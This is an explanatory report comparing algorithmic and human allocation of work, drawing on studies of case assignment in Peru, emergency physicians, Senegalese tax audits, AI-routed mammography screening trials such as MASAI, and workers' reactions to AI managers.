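Managers tended to give complex cases to experienced analysts. On their lists, a case was 15 points more likely to be complex if the analyst had above-median experience of legal analysis. On the algorithm's lists the difference was 3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, as expected when cases are assigned at random. Almost all of the decline in timely completion under the algorithm came from complex cases, where the rate fell by 9 to 10 points, compared with less than 1 point for simpler cases. That contrast is again significant only at the 10 percent level, and in another version of the analysis it is smaller and not significant.

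Ferreira and Cermeño León interpret this as a sign that managers used tacit knowledge of which analysts suited which cases. They mention writing quality, familiarity with a sector and reliability under time pressure, all of which team leaders would pick up from daily contact, but they measured none of these. They did measure experience and complexity, which were both in the agency's files, and a programmer could have added a rule that sends complex cases to experienced analysts. To the extent that this matching explains the loss, the algorithm failed because its designers left out recorded information, which is much easier to fix than a lack of tacit knowledge.

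Timing may have made it harder to fix here. The agency ran the algorithm in June, before it had hired 34 of the analysts, so some of the lists were for people nobody could yet identify. By the time the agency distributed the cases in August and September, the managers may have known who the newcomers were.

The algorithm also equalized workloads, which might have helped by making the work feel fairer, as it apparently did in an experiment at an Alibaba warehouse. There was no sign of this in Peru. The algorithm did no better in teams with more unequal workloads, and teams whose leaders divided cases less evenly had an on-time completion rate 17 percentage points higher. Those leaders may have given more cases to their fastest analysts, in which case an equal split would have wasted some of the team's capacity, though the paper doesn't test this.

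### Doctors who can see who is busy

Soft information can also include how busy someone really is. Chan (2014), in *Teamwork and Moral Hazard among Emergency Department Physicians*, studied 380,699 visits to an American emergency department over six years. The department had two areas, each usually staffed by two physicians. In one area, the physicians always divided the arriving patients between themselves. In the other, a triage nurse assigned each patient to a physician until March 2010, when the department let those physicians divide the patients themselves too. Most of the physicians worked in both areas, so Chan could compare the same people under both systems.

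The change shortened patients' stays by 11 to 15 percent, or 20 to 25 minutes. Chan found no significant change in deaths within 30 days, hospital admissions, return visits or the cost of care, though the estimate for deaths was too imprecise to rule out a modest increase.

Most of the gain came from reducing what Chan calls foot-dragging, rather than from giving patients to the physician best able to treat them. Under the nurse's system, physicians could avoid new patients by keeping their current ones longer and so appearing busy. Chan detected this by checking whether stays grew longer when more people were waiting, since a discharge is then most likely to bring a new patient. Under the nurse's system, each additional patient arriving per hour lengthened stays by 0.6 percent. When physicians divided the work themselves, extra arrivals had no effect on stays, and this difference accounts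 for essentially the whole improvement.

The nurse could see on a screen how many patients each physician had, but a colleague in the same area could also see whether the physician was talking to nurses or whether staff kept going into a patient's room. Being watched mattered even when the colleague had no say in who got the next patient. Under the nurse's system, physicians responded about five times as strongly to extra arrivals when no other physician was working in the same area.

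Chan compared physicians with a nurse, so the study doesn't show that physicians would beat an algorithm. But an algorithm that relied on the same screen would have the same problem. If the insurer's router sends the next claim to whichever clerk has the fewest open ones, a clerk can get less work by closing claims slowly. The other four clerks would probably notice before the router's records showed anything unusual. The department also chose to put both areas under the nurse's system in May 2011, found that efficiency fell significantly, and reversed the decision the following January.

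### Two experiments in Senegal

Two experiments with Senegal's tax administration reached opposite conclusions about whether officials know more than an algorithm. They concern which firms to audit and how much a property is worth, rather than which official should handle a case, but they help to show when officials' judgment includes something missing from the data.

The audit experiment in *How to target enforcement at scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) split the selection of the year's cases between inspectors and a risk score. For full audits at the firm's premises, each tax unit picked half of the cases and the score picked the rest. For desk audits, each inspector picked 45 percent, the score picked another 45 percent and the researchers drew the last 10 percent at random. The score was a simple formula that inspectors could understand. It flagged firms whose tax returns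 disagreed with customs records, government payments or reports from trading partners, and firms that reported very differently from similar ones.

In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (2025), Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues found that the inspectors chose audits better than the algorithm did. The algorithm's audits were 17 percentage points less likely to take place and detected 47 percent less evasion than the inspectors' audits. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. The size of the gap in detected evasion is uncertain, since another version of the abstract reports 89 percent. Bachas and colleagues estimate that a machine-learning algorithm would have found only moderately more evasion than the simple formula.

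Part of the gap may reflect effort, because the inspectors also carried out the audits and could work harder on the firms they had picked. Their managers could not change their pay to prevent this. The inspectors' advantage also seems to have depended on whether the files included records from third parties. In the 2022 analysis, audits of firms picked by the score were more likely to uncover evasion than audits of firms picked by inspectors when those records existed, and less likely when they did not. The later revisions make that analysis less reliable, but the pattern is what one would expect if inspectors knew things about firms that left few records.

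In the property experiment, by contrast, the algorithm was more accurate than the officials. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) studied a tax census of more than 41,600 properties in Dakar. In 47 neighborhoods, officials estimated each property's value on the spot. In another 47, an algorithm calculated it from satellite images and the features that officials had recorded. Measured against certified assessors' valuations of 2,289 properties, the algorithm's errors were 45 percent smaller than the officials'. A version that left out everything the officials had recorded was more accurate still, with errors 56 percent smaller, because some of what they recorded was wrong.

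Knebelmann and colleagues think the officials undervalued expensive properties because they lacked knowledge, not because they were doing favors for owners, since they also undervalued them when judging from photographs, with nothing to gain. The officials had an advantage on the cheapest fifth of properties, which they were less likely to overvalue. There they also came closer to the algorithm when they had met the owner or when the property was rented. The researchers suggest that, if the government wants to avoid overvaluing cheap homes, it should leave those to officials and the rest to the algorithm.

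Knebelmann and colleagues attribute the contrast partly to the data available. They could calibrate their algorithm on 4,916 professional valuations, which served as correct answers, but nobody had a list of the firms that were evading tax. The auditors were also highly skilled, while the field officials in Dakar had less training than the assessors.

### Where each side has the advantage

These studies suggest that an algorithm needs feedback before it can replace a good manager. In tax enforcement, past audits can supply some of that feedback. Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, in *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, used Italian tax records to estimate that replacing the least promising 10 percent of audits with an algorithm's choices would raise detected evasion by as much as 38 percent. The estimate comes from audits that officials had selected, and nobody tested the algorithm's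 choices in an experiment. It also leaves 90 percent of the officials' choices in place, so it is better evidence for correcting their worst choices than for replacing the officials.

Feedback about cases is not enough when workers differ in ways that nobody records, and a larger volume of work helps less than one might expect. If the insurer doubles both its claims and its staff, it will learn about hail claims twice as fast, but its record of each clerk will grow no faster than before. A supervisor who sees five clerks every day may know them well, but a manager with 200 clerks in three cities has little soft information about most of them and would probably allocate work better with an algorithm's help.

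Managers can also misuse their discretion, for example by giving easy cases to friends. Ferreira and Cermeño León cite research on cash transfers and corruption in which limiting officials' discretion helped. Whether it helps in a given office depends on how much favoritism exists there. The Senegalese audit algorithm did not detectably reduce corruption.

The insurer could split the two decisions between the model and the supervisor. The model could decide which claims go to the staff, since that requires only an estimate of how well clerks do on average, and the supervisor could decide which clerk gets each claim. At two minutes per claim, assigning 200 claims a week would take the supervisor a little under seven hours, and much less if the supervisor only changed the assignments that looked wrong.

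Ferreira and Cermeño León call for a test of algorithms that managers can override. A good version would have four groups with the same kinds of cases and the same rules about workload:

- Managers assign every case.
- An algorithm deals the cases out as in Peru, without using any information about the analysts' skills.
- An algorithm matches cases to analysts using everything in the records, such as experience and past speed.
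- The same matching algorithm proposes an assignment, and managers can ask to change it.

If the matching algorithm did as well as the managers, the Peruvian loss probably came from poor design. In the last group, the researchers should grant only half of the managers' requests for changes, chosen at random. If analysts did better on cases where the researchers granted the request than on cases where they refused it, the managers must have known something useful that the algorithm missed. If the analysts did worse, the managers were acting on favoritism or mistaken impressions. The experiment would have to be much larger than the one in Peru. Judging by the margin of error there, it would need about 100 analysts in each group to detect a 5-point difference reliably.

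## Breast screening: an AI decides how many radiologists read each mammogram

The Swedish breast cancer screening trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) is the largest randomized test so far of letting a machine allocate human attention. It included 105,915 women, whereas Ferreira and Cermeño León could compare only 95 analysts in Peru. For about half of the women, an AI system determined whether one radiologist or two would read the mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast.

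European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine each woman's images. They can recall her for further tests if something looks suspicious. Difficult cases may go to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together. Nearly all of this work goes into healthy breasts, since double reading in the trial found cancer in only five of every 1,000 women. The second reader accounts for few of those cancers. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, and a screening program could save a lot of their time if it could identify which women need a second reader.

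The danger is that it would miss more cancers. Some of these would be diagnosed before the next screening round as interval cancers, which generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. Some interval cancers are fast-growing tumors that screening didn't overlook, but in 20 to 30 percent of cases the previous mammogram, in hindsight, shows highly suspicious signs.

### How MASAI divided the reading

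People wrote the allocation policy and the AI applied it, so MASAI tested the middle position. For women in the AI group, the procedure had five steps:

1. The AI, a commercial product called Transpara, gave the examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. Software sent examinations with scores of 1 to 9 to one radiologist and those with a score of 10 to two. The second radiologist could see the first one's assessment.
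3. The radiologist, who could see the score, read the images without further help.
4. For scores of 8 to 10, the radiologist then switched on marks that the AI had placed on suspicious areas.
5. The radiologist cleared the woman, recalled her or referred her case to a consensus meeting. The trial's instructions were to recall the riskiest 1 percent unless the AI had obviously raised a false alarm.

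In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. Examinations that the AI failed to process also got standard double reading. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's examinations they would read. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

The developers had calibrated the scores so that about a tenth of examinations would receive each one. In the trial, only 7.2 percent scored 10, so fewer women got a second reader than the calibration implied. Radiologists also kept authority over recalls. They recalled only 38.9 percent of the women in the highest-risk group, despite the instruction (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

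### Less reading and more cancers

The researchers published their results in three stages. Lång and colleagues first checked whether the procedure was safe, using the first 80,033 women. Screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group. The researchers could have stopped the trial if the AI group's rate had fallen to three. Hernström and colleagues then reported detection and workload for all the women. Interval cancers took two more years to count, and the results are in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

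| Full trial | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings, including consensus meetings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
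| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44.2 percent less reading and detected 29 percent more cancers, with only seven more false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers, including interval cancers, that screening detected. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists did not recall.

The trial mainly tested whether the AI group would have more interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 percent in return for the saved work. The rate was 12 percent lower in the AI group, with a margin of error from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so the trial narrowly met its criterion. It did not show that AI prevents interval cancers, although some news reports presented the 12 percent as an established reduction. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*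 gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a margin of error from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

The rise in sensitivity is also hard to interpret, because sensitivity goes up with every extra cancer found at screening, whether or not finding it helped the woman. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Adding the cancers found at screening brings the totals to 420 and 355, though random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of women with cancer. Chance may account for some of the 65 extra cancers. Others are probably tumors that double reading would have found at the next round, in which case the AI group benefited from earlier treatment. The rest might never have caused symptoms, in which case those women were treated unnecessarily.

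Hernström and colleagues found some reassuring signs. Of the 76 additional cancers detected at screening, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The AI group had no more low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, the kind most likely to stay harmless, than the comparison group. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel concluded that the pattern suggests real clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis. The next screening round will be a better test, because if the AI group's cancers were detected earlier, that group should have fewer left to find.

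### How much of this came from the routing

MASAI introduced the routing, the scores and the marks together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. But the routing alone is unlikely to explain the 76 additional cancers. If radiologists had read each image exactly as they did in the control group, removing second readings could only have lowered the number they found. The increase must therefore have come from the marks, the scores, the instruction about the riskiest 1 percent, some other change in how people read, or chance.

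Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to change how radiologists read. They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women if they knew that cancer was rare among low scores, and to miss fewer tumors if they knew that it was common among high scores. Radiologists could therefore take an examination's place in the double-reading list as a warning that cancer was more likely. The researchers saw no sign that this bias did harm, but they cautioned that radiologists could come to rely too heavily on the AI over time.

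The routing alone might have missed roughly 3 to 13 cancers. If a second reader adds 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women, double reading all 53,043 women in the AI group would have added about 23, some of which the routing would still have caught. In earlier studies with the same version of the AI, 87 to 90 percent of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10, but only 45 percent of interval cancers did. The lower estimate assumes that the tumors only a second reader notices are like those found at screening, and the higher one assumes that they are like interval cancers.

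Either way, the AI would have kept a good part of the benefit of double reading with 3,800 second readings instead of 53,000. Most of the time saved came from dropping second readings, which doesn't require AI. Giving every woman a single reader would have saved slightly more. The AI's contribution was to choose which mammograms still got a second reading.

MASAI also had no group in which people made that choice, so it doesn't show that the AI chose better than a radiologist would have. Its other results may not carry over to every program, because all the reading took place at one Swedish center with a low recall rate, one make of mammography machine, one AI product and mostly experienced radiologists.

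### When no radiologist looks

The AI group's radiologists still read every examination, including the ones the AI rated safest. The last column of the table below uses the 2023 results to estimate how much time this took. It assumes, as Lång and colleagues did, that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour, and it leaves out consensus meetings.

| Risk score | Women | Cancers detected | Women per cancer | Reading time per cancer |
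|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,100 | about 100 hours |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 | about 4 hours |
| 10 (two readers) | 2,875 | 208 | 14 | about 33 minutes |

If nobody had read the examinations with scores of 1 to 7, the AI group's remaining workload would have fallen by about two thirds, and screening would have missed six of the 244 cancers detected in that group. The people who set the policy should decide whether 100 hours of a radiologist's time is too much to spend on finding one cancer, which depends partly on what else the radiologists would do with the time.

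An AI that scores only the images can't take into account symptoms that women report, such as a lump. Of the 440 women whom radiologists recalled from the single-reading list, 114 had reported symptoms. Swedish radiologists recall such women when they can't safely call the mammogram normal. A screening program that let the AI clear women on its own would need a fixed rule that sends everyone with symptoms to a person.

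A trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested this kind of arrangement. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the AI again scored examinations from 1 to 10. Those with scores of 1 to 7, about 70 percent, were classified as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. The trial applied both this strategy and standard double reading to the same 31,301 women. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the AI strategy cut the reading workload by 63.6 percent and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also raised the recall rate from 4.8 to 5.5 percent. In total, there were about 220 more recalls and 30 more cancers detected.

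Every woman in the Córdoba trial went through both strategies, so the trial comes closer than MASAI to measuring how many cancers are missed because of routing. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI strategy found 54 cancers that standard reading missed, and standard reading found 24 that the AI strategy missed. The AI had scored 11 of those 24 as low risk, so under the AI strategy no radiologist would have seen them. Those 11 are almost 6 percent of the 198 cancers that standard reading found, a larger loss than the Swedish figures would suggest.

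Nine of the 11 occurred in tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds a three-dimensional image. *ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, notes that the evidence on AI is more limited for tomosynthesis. A screening program might therefore need a different threshold for each type of image, or might keep people reading all the tomosynthesis examinations.

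### Radiologists who chose when to use the AI

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes Germany's PRAIM study, which left more of the choice to people. Two radiologists read every examination as usual, but each could choose case by case whether to use software with AI support. The AI tagged 56.7 percent of examinations as normal. It also provided a "safety net" for the 1.5 percent it rated most suspicious. If a radiologist was about to clear one of these, an alert showed where to look again.

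The study covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group. They also recalled a slightly smaller share of women in the AI group. The safety net led radiologists to diagnose 204 cancers they would otherwise have missed.

The adjustment matters because some radiologists chose to use the AI software only to read the examinations it had tagged as normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest. So they weren't using the AI on the examinations where its safety net could have helped. They switched for practical reasons. For much of the study, the AI software couldn't zoom in on all four images at once, and its annotations did not display well in other programs during consensus meetings.

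This behavior also put more of the women with cancer into the control group, so Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis to give more weight to examinations about equally likely to be read with or without AI. Before adjustment, the detection rates were only 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000. Their checks supported the adjusted result, but it is less secure than a randomized trial's, and the team included staff of the company that makes the AI.

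Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Reading would have fallen by 56.7 percent and recalls by 15 percent, while detection would still have been 16.7 percent higher than in the control group. In the AI group, only 20 of the 1,679 detected cancers came from these examinations. That may be an undercount, because radiologists who saw the tag might have looked less closely. They found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 normal-tagged examinations in the AI group, compared with 0.23 in the control group. These rates are based on 20 and 25 cancers in groups that radiologists had partly selected, so the difference could have other causes. Follow-up on interval cancers should help to settle the question.

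### Where screening programs use AI

Denmark's Capital Region adopted AI without a randomized trial. *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues) compared women aged 50 to 69 screened before and after the change. Reading fell by 33.5 percent and recalls by 20.5 percent, and radiologists found about one more cancer per 1,000 women, according to the summary in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a British study. The saving in reading is similar to MASAI's, but other things may have changed between the two periods. The Danish system also combined sorting with decision support, so the same uncertainty remains about the effect of the sorting.

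By 2026, several programs in Sweden and Denmark had introduced AI, mostly because they lacked staff, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. Some clinics in Hungary and the United States use it too. Some of these uses involve routing, but AI can also mark suspicious areas or replace one reader for every woman. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes Britain's EDITH trial, which plans to include 700,000 women at 30 sites and have software replace the second reader. This division of labor is fixed, like the rule that sends every injury claim to a clerk. In ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier Swedish study of the same idea, one radiologist and an AI found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists did, with 4 percent fewer recalls.

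AI can also allocate MRI scans. In ScreenTrustMRI, another Swedish study, the AI picked out women who had a high risk of cancer despite a clear mammogram, and some of them then had an MRI scan. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among those who had the scan. This comparison shows the value of scanning women whom the AI selects, but researchers would also have to scan women chosen in some other way to show that the AI selects well.

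Professional bodies broadly favor using AI in breast screening but have not agreed on how to divide the reading between AI and radiologists. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel holds that MASAI confirms a role for AI-supported reading in future screening. Eisemann and colleagues call for urgent work to bring AI into screening guidelines, but say that someone must first define when it may replace double reading and examine the risks and legal implications. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the EDITH trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

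There is less evidence about what the women think. Only 172 of the 106,106 who came for screening during MASAI (0.2 percent) opted out. This suggests that few objected strongly, but it is weak evidence of how many approved. The invitation letter mentioned the study, a woman had to speak up at her appointment to decline, and a radiologist would read her images in either group. Women might feel differently about a program in which no person looks at most of the images.

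Radiologists' published comments are mostly about keeping their role. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, praised MASAI for using AI to sort cases and support decisions without replacing the radiologist. He considered this a realistic and acceptable way to reorganize the work. This is one specialist's opinion of an arrangement in which radiologists still see every woman's images, so it can't be extended to the Córdoba design.

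### A trial of routing alone

The MASAI team has begun to separate the effects. Lång told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that running the same AI on the control group's examinations will let the researchers compare radiologists' performance at low and high scores with and without the AI's help. The same data could show how the AI scored cancers that the first reader cleared and the second caught, which are the cancers that could be missed when the AI assigns only one reader.

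The obvious next step would be to repeat MASAI with the scores and marks hidden from the radiologists and add a group in which the first radiologist chooses who gets a second reader, but this trial would need larger groups than MASAI's to distinguish a good allocator from a mediocre one. A second reader finds only about 22 more cancers per 50,000 women, and chance alone could easily change the number detected in a group of that size by 30.

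Testing every allocator on the same women, as the Córdoba researchers did, would be more efficient. Two radiologists would read each examination independently, with no information from the AI, so no woman would lose a reader. The first radiologist would also rate how much the examination needed a second look, and the AI would record its own score. Researchers would then work out which 7 percent of examinations each allocator would have sent to a second reader, and count how many of the cancers that only the second radiologist caught were in that group.

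The AI might have an advantage, because a radiologist who overlooks a tumor has no particular reason to doubt the image. But the radiologist might know about a lump, or recognize a kind of image that is easy to misread. If the AI would have picked 70 percent of these cancers and the radiologists 50 percent, it would take roughly 100 of them to establish the difference. Finding that many would mean screening about 230,000 women, a third of the number planned for EDITH.

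This design would not show how radiologists read when they know that nobody will check their work. To learn that, researchers would have to use the AI's routing for a randomly chosen half of the women, still without showing anyone the scores or marks, and count the interval cancers in both halves.

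## How people respond to being assigned work by an AI

The radiologists in MASAI worked from lists that software had drawn up. Even if the software picks the right cases, the arrangement can fail if the people assigned them resent it or work less well. Researchers have measured how people expect to feel about being managed by an AI, how satisfied they are after working under one, and how much they get done. These results can differ. A clerk at the insurer might say in a survey that she would hate taking claims from a router, find after a month that she likes the claims it sends, and still settle fewer of them.

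### What people expect

*Toward human-centered AI management* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024) surveyed 488 people in Britain. Two thirds disapproved of replacing human managers with AI, about twice the share who disapproved of AI assistants or co-workers. People who feared losing their autonomy, or having nobody to appeal to, were especially unlikely to accept AI managers. Acceptance was only weakly related to whether people thought the AI would be competent.

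But a manager does much more than allocate work. The most unpopular idea in the survey was an AI that tries to understand workers' feelings, which 73 percent opposed. Earlier studies that Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan review found people relatively open to AI that schedules their work, so the two-thirds figure probably overstates opposition to an AI that only allocates work.

Wheeler and colleagues also asked their American participants how far an AI should take the lead in a joint task with a person. The average answer was 2.65 on a five-point scale, slightly below the middle. Participants trusted a human-AI team about as much as a human worker (3.43 and 3.41) and an AI agent alone somewhat less (3.02). The sample was favorable to AI, with 62 percent having a positive attitude toward it. But the participants were imagining an AI that worked for them. Someone who would let an agent take the lead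 in planning a vacation might still object to an AI assigning her tasks at work.

Surveys like these often ask people to imagine an AI manager, and the answers tend to be more negative than those of workers who already have one. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan think both kinds of study are biased. People who imagine a change overestimate how strongly and how long they will react to it. They have also read mostly bad news about AI managers, and may answer the easier question of how they feel about the change today. Studies of existing workplaces are biased in the opposite direction. Companies adopt AI management first where it suits the work, the workers who stay may be the ones who mind it least, and people who fear for their jobs may praise the system. These studies also seldom have a comparison group.

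Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan ran an experiment with 504 workers on Mechanical Turk. Each took a 15-minute personality test, and either an algorithm or a researcher decided whether they had taken it seriously enough to earn a $1.30 bonus. About 64 percent of workers in each group took it seriously. The two groups also reported similar motivation and were about equally willing to do such a task again. Their fairness ratings depended on the verdict they received, whether it came from the algorithm or the researcher.

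The experiment suggests that people may mind an AI manager less when they have one than when they imagine one for a survey, but a short test is very different from a job. The two studies also had different participants and questions, which may explain part of the gap. In addition, the algorithm in the experiment judged people's effort but didn't assign them any work.

### Cases that suit the person

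Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, tested having an AI divide work between itself and people. They trained one model to recognize objects in distorted photographs and another to predict whether a person would recognize them. Under this deferral rule, the AI passed an image to a person when the second model was more confident than the first.

Each of 196 online participants then classified 20 images. One group received images that they knew the AI had delegated, and also saw five images that the AI had kept. A second group received delegated images without knowing that an AI had chosen them, and a third received images picked at random.

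| | Delegated images, participants told | Delegated images, participants not told | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images classified correctly | 84.5% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Satisfaction with the task (1–5) | 3.65 | 3.62 | 3.35 |
| Confidence in own ability (1–7) | 5.29 | 5.37 | 4.63 |

The AI alone would have classified 60 percent of the delegated images correctly. Together, the informed participants' answers and the AI's own were 80.0 percent accurate, compared with 75.8 percent for the AI alone. These figures imply that the AI delegated about 17 percent of the images.

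Participants who knew that an AI had chosen their images did no better or worse than those who didn't know, and were about equally satisfied. The benefit therefore came from the images, which the AI had selected because people were likely to recognize them.

Hemmer and colleagues attribute much of the effect to self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability to do a task. In their analysis, it accounts for all of the rise in satisfaction but only a small part of the rise in accuracy, about 0.5 of the 3.4 extra images that informed participants got right. However, they measured self-efficacy after the task, so recognizing most of their images may have raised participants' confidence, rather than the other way around.

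If so, satisfaction depends on the routing rule. A confidence threshold would send clerks the truck accidents they usually get wrong, and they might end the week feeling less capable. The deferral rule would not send them those claims, but when clerks' time is short, even a router that ranks claims by expected gain may send them mostly difficult ones.

The experiment, which took about ten minutes, shows that people can enjoy work an AI has selected for them. No group received images that a human supervisor had chosen, so the experiment does not show whether people accept an AI's choices as readily as a supervisor's.

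### The same lists from a different source

*The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in an Alibaba warehouse in China that compared work assigned by an algorithm with work assigned by a human. The workers were pickers, who collect the items on a list from the warehouse shelves. Some lists have heavier items or require more walking. Pickers worry about how fairly a human manager distributes the lists, according to *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*, an article from McGill University's Delve.

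For 15 days, half the pickers received their lists from a person, and the other half got theirs from a machine by scanning a bar code. The person was secretly following the same algorithm as the machine, according to Washington University's Olin Blog, and the lists were equally difficult in both groups.

The pickers who used the machine rated the assignment process about one standard deviation fairer, a large difference. They also picked 17.9 percent more efficiently, or 15.6 percent after adjustment for differences in workers, workload and time of day. The effect lasted beyond the first day, and a second experiment with other workers at the company gave similar results. But UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* reports that the first experiment had only 50 workers. A few unusually fast pickers in one group could therefore have affected the result, even though the workers completed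 nearly 4,500 lists.

The same algorithm produced both sets of lists, so the experiment tested the effect of labeling, not the quality of the allocation. An algorithm can divide work evenly and still match people and cases badly, as one apparently did in Peru. The label's effect might fade if workers noticed that the algorithm kept giving the heavy lists to the same people.

It is also unclear whether the pickers liked the algorithm or just distrusted the person. Before the experiment, they had taken printed lists from a pile on a table. Neither group kept that system, so the gap could have arisen because the machine raised productivity or because the human distributor lowered it. Taking a list from a person may also involve conversation or waiting that scanning a code does not.

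The result may not apply to skilled work either. Pickers mostly want equal lists, but a clerk who is good at spotting fraud may want a supervisor who knows that and gives her the suspicious claims.

### Letting a robot plan the work

In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) varied who allocated the work. Twenty-four people, recruited around a university campus, each assembled Lego models three times with a robot and a human assistant, and had a different amount of control over the allocation each time. The robot always decided the order of the tasks.

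| Who allocated the tasks | Planning time | Assembly time |
|---|---|---|
| The participant allocated all of them | 315 seconds | 582 seconds |
| The participant chose their own, and the robot allocated the rest | 108 seconds | 564 seconds |
| The robot allocated all of them | 30 seconds | 520 seconds |

Letting the robot allocate everything saved almost six minutes compared with letting the participant do it. Nearly five of those minutes were planning time, and participants might have planned faster with practice.

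Participants in Gombolay and colleagues' study were most willing to work with the robot again if it allocated all the tasks, though the researchers had expected people to prefer choosing their own. One participant called planning for three workers "a headache." This fits the earlier finding by Bailey and colleagues that deciding when to use automation adds to people's workload. But one participant who preferred to allocate everything found it "soul-sucking" to take the thinking away from workers, and some wanted the robot to assign tasks while letting people override it.

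Assigning the tasks was well suited to a machine because the software had data on how long each worker took over each task, and the only aim was to finish quickly. A claims supervisor has to consider things that nobody has measured, and clerks have to work under the allocation for much longer than 15 minutes.

In a second experiment, a person took the robot's place and pretended to plan with pen and paper, but the same software made the plans. Participants felt that this person liked, trusted and respected them more than the robot did. So people may think a machine assigns work more fairly than a human does, as in the warehouse, and still feel less appreciated by it.

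### Warehouses and delivery platforms

Research on workers who spend years under such systems is much less encouraging. Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, studied Amazon warehouse workers for two years by observing their online communities and interviewing 16 of them. Amazon tracks labor through handheld devices and through bar codes on products and workers' badges, and sets how fast people should work. The records don't always match the work done, so someone has to correct them. Workers felt the company treated them as numbers, and they developed what they call "tricks" to resist the tracking. Earlier warehouse studies that Cheon and Erickson review found that managers use productivity scores as grounds for discipline or dismissal.

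Platform workers report some of the same problems. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) cites research on ride-hailing and delivery workers who drove longer hours for lower earnings under AI management. Cheon and Erickson review platform studies that describe social isolation and limited career prospects. But they also review a study in which food couriers under a more lenient system learned to choose their tasks, hours and vehicles to their own advantage, and another in which tracking made women feel safer.

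Much of this harm doesn't come from allocation. A company can let software choose each worker's next task without setting a target rate or dismissing people who miss it. It could also track and discipline workers who get every task from a human supervisor. Earnings depend mainly on what the platform pays for each job, although allocation also affects them, since a driver who is given short trips with long waits earns less.

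Allocation can still add to the pressure. A device that assigns the next task as soon as the last one ends removes the pauses in which people used to rest or talk. It can also record how long each task took, which makes monitoring easier. Workers no longer choose what they do next.

Some evidence suggests that this last loss matters by itself. De Lombaert, Braekers and colleagues (2025) argue in *The value of participatory order assignments in warehousing* that central planning erodes pickers' autonomy and interferes with their well-being and productivity. *Comparative study on the effects of granting more decision autonomy* describes a system that let 18 order pickers choose their next order. Psychosocial well-being, which includes job satisfaction and motivation, improved significantly among these pickers and among participants in a laboratory version. The 18 pickers had volunteered, so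 they may have been unusually keen to choose. None of the warehouse or platform studies removed the monitoring while keeping the allocation, so it is unclear exactly how much harm each causes. Still, targets, surveillance and pay explain the worst complaints more directly than allocation does.

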